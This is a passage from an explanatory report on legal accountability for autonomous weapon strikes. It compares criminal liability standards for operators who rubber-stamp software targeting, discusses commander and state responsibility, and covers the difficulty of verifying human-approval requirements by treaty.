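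Prosecutors might instead charge her with causing excessive harm to civilians in an attack on a genuine military target. But the court's rules require that she herself judged the harm excessive compared with the military advantage. If she trusted software that failed to detect people near the target, she never made that judgement.

Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, has proposed treating wilful blindness as knowledge. This would apply to an operator who realises the car is very probably civilian and deliberately avoids finding out. Coco found no ruling by the court that adopted the idea, and even if the court did adopt it, a prosecutor might be unable to prove intent. The proposal also wouldn't cover most complacent operators, because they don't suspect anything.

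Some courts apply broader tests. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough, which means foreseeing that civilians might be the target and accepting that possibility. A country could also make it a crime to attack civilians through negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table shows roughly how each test would treat the operator.

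| What the operator thought about the car | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew it was civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| She suspected it might be and accepted the risk | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| She suspected nothing, but a reasonable operator would have | Not guilty | Usually not guilty | Guilty if the lapse was serious enough |
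| She suspected nothing and had no reason to | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A complacent operator usually belongs in the third row, where she is likely to be convicted only under a negligence standard. If her commander gave her 20 seconds for a check that takes 15 minutes, she may belong in the fourth row, because a reasonable person in her position might have missed the error too. Nominal approval caused by workload could therefore go unpunished even under a negligence law.

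Coco suggests that lawmakers consider crimes of negligence, or strict liability, which requires no proof of what the operator thought. Sentences could be lighter than for deliberate crimes. He hopes this would encourage operators to take more care, and Skitka's finding that accountability reduced automation bias gives him some support. But an operator who fears prison may also refuse correct attacks, which could lead to deaths on her own side. Strict liability is harsher than negligence because a court could convict an operator who checked everything she could.

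Coco also mentions requiring operators to explain why they approved an attack or chose not to veto it. This would address nominal approval more directly than prosecution does. It would work when an army plans to bomb a building the next day, but an operator with ten seconds to veto a strike could write her explanation only afterward, and a busy operator might paste the same sentence into every form.

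### The responsibility of commanders and states

People who doubt the responsibility gap argue that somebody always sends the weapon. A commander is responsible for his own orders, so he can't excuse an indiscriminate attack by blaming the software. Suppose he orders strikes on a list of 1,000 people, knowing that about 10% of the names are wrong. He may honestly think that any given person on the list is probably a militant, yet he can be almost certain that the list includes civilians. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read "knowledge" as something close to certainty, so a prosecutor could argue that he knew the list included civilians. Proving that he intended to attack them would be harder.

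It is harder to punish a commander for what his operators missed. The law of command responsibility covers leaders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The orthodox view is that a subordinate must be human, so a weapon's mistake doesn't count. And if the operator lacked the required state of mind, she committed no crime for her commander to answer for. Coco discusses a proposal by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias to hold commanders responsible for the prohibited act even if nobody beneath them was culpable, but few lawyers accept it so far.

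States are responsible for what their armed forces do, and that responsibility doesn't generally require a guilty operator. In 1996, eight years after the Navy shot down Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed aboard, without admitting legal liability. The settlement didn't require the Navy to change how it supervised Aegis. State responsibility can lead to compensation for victims, but it is a slow and uncertain way to make armed forces check their targets.

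### Checking whether armies comply

Even a treaty that required human approval would be difficult to enforce, because approval can depend on a software setting. Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting them. But if they examined a drone and found that it attacked only after a person marked the target, its owner could load different software the next day, and the drone would look the same.

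After a strike, outsiders may have only the wreckage to examine. The Zaporizhzhia drone revealed a lot because its files were unencrypted, but an army that wanted to hide what its drone did could encrypt the files or erase them on impact. Finding an antenna wouldn't prove that the crew controlled the drone, since they might not have used it.

A treaty could require a working control link on every weapon that attacks people. Inspectors could then check for the link's hardware, which is easier than checking code. But jamming can cut the link, so the weapon would also have to hold its fire whenever that happened, and that depends on code.

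A ban can be useful even if verification is poor. Parties to the same UN convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without setting up inspections, and armies have largely kept to the ban. But armies lost little by giving up those lasers, whereas an army that waits for approval under heavy jamming may lose most of its drones.

Nominal approval leaves even less for an inspector to find, because wreckage can't show whether the operator looked at the evidence before she approved the strike. Her army may have logs of which files she opened and how long she spent on them. A treaty would have to require armies to keep these logs and show them to independent investigators after a disputed strike. Armies would resist, since the logs could also reveal their intelligence sources and how their weapons find targets.
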